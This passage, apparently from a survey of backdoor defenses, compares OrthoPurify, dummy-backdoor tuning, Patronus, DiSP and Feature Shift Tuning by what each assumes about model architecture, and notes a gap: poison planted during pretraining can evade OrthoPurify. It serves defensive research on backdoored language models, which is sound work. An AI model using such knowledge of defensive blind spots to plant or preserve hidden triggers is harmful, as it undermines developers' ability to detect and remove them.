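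### Which methods depend on the architecture

| Method | What it assumes about the model | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| OrthoPurify | Weight matrices, plus a trustworthy copy from before the suspect tuning | A few dozen clean examples |
| Dummy backdoor | Only that the defender can tune it | The attacker's aim and matching examples |
| Patronus | It turns a text into a representation and has a fixed vocabulary | Clean text, and triggers that are words |
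| DiSP | It takes images and generates text by filling in blanks | The suspect training data and control of training |

DiSP depends most clearly on architecture, since ordinary language models do not learn to fill in blanks. Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus mainly on models like BERT. Patronus also worked on GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter text generator, but only for classifying texts.

The other two methods apply more widely. OrthoPurify worked on an image classifier and on LLaVA when the attacker had tuned all 7 billion of its parameters. Iwahana and colleagues got similar results with Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters.

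Feature Shift Tuning would be hard to apply directly to language models because it resets the last layer. A small clean dataset can retrain that layer in a classifier with ten or even 200 classes. A language model's last layer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so resetting it would probably destroy the model's ability to write, and a few thousand examples would be unlikely to restore that ability.

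OrthoPurify needs a trustworthy earlier copy of the model, and this requirement matters most for the attack that Souly and colleagues studied. If the poison entered during pretraining, the published weights already contain the backdoor, so subtracting them from the tuned weights hides it. The dummy-backdoor method needs no earlier copy, but Iwahana and colleagues tested it only on backdoors introduced during fine-tuning.
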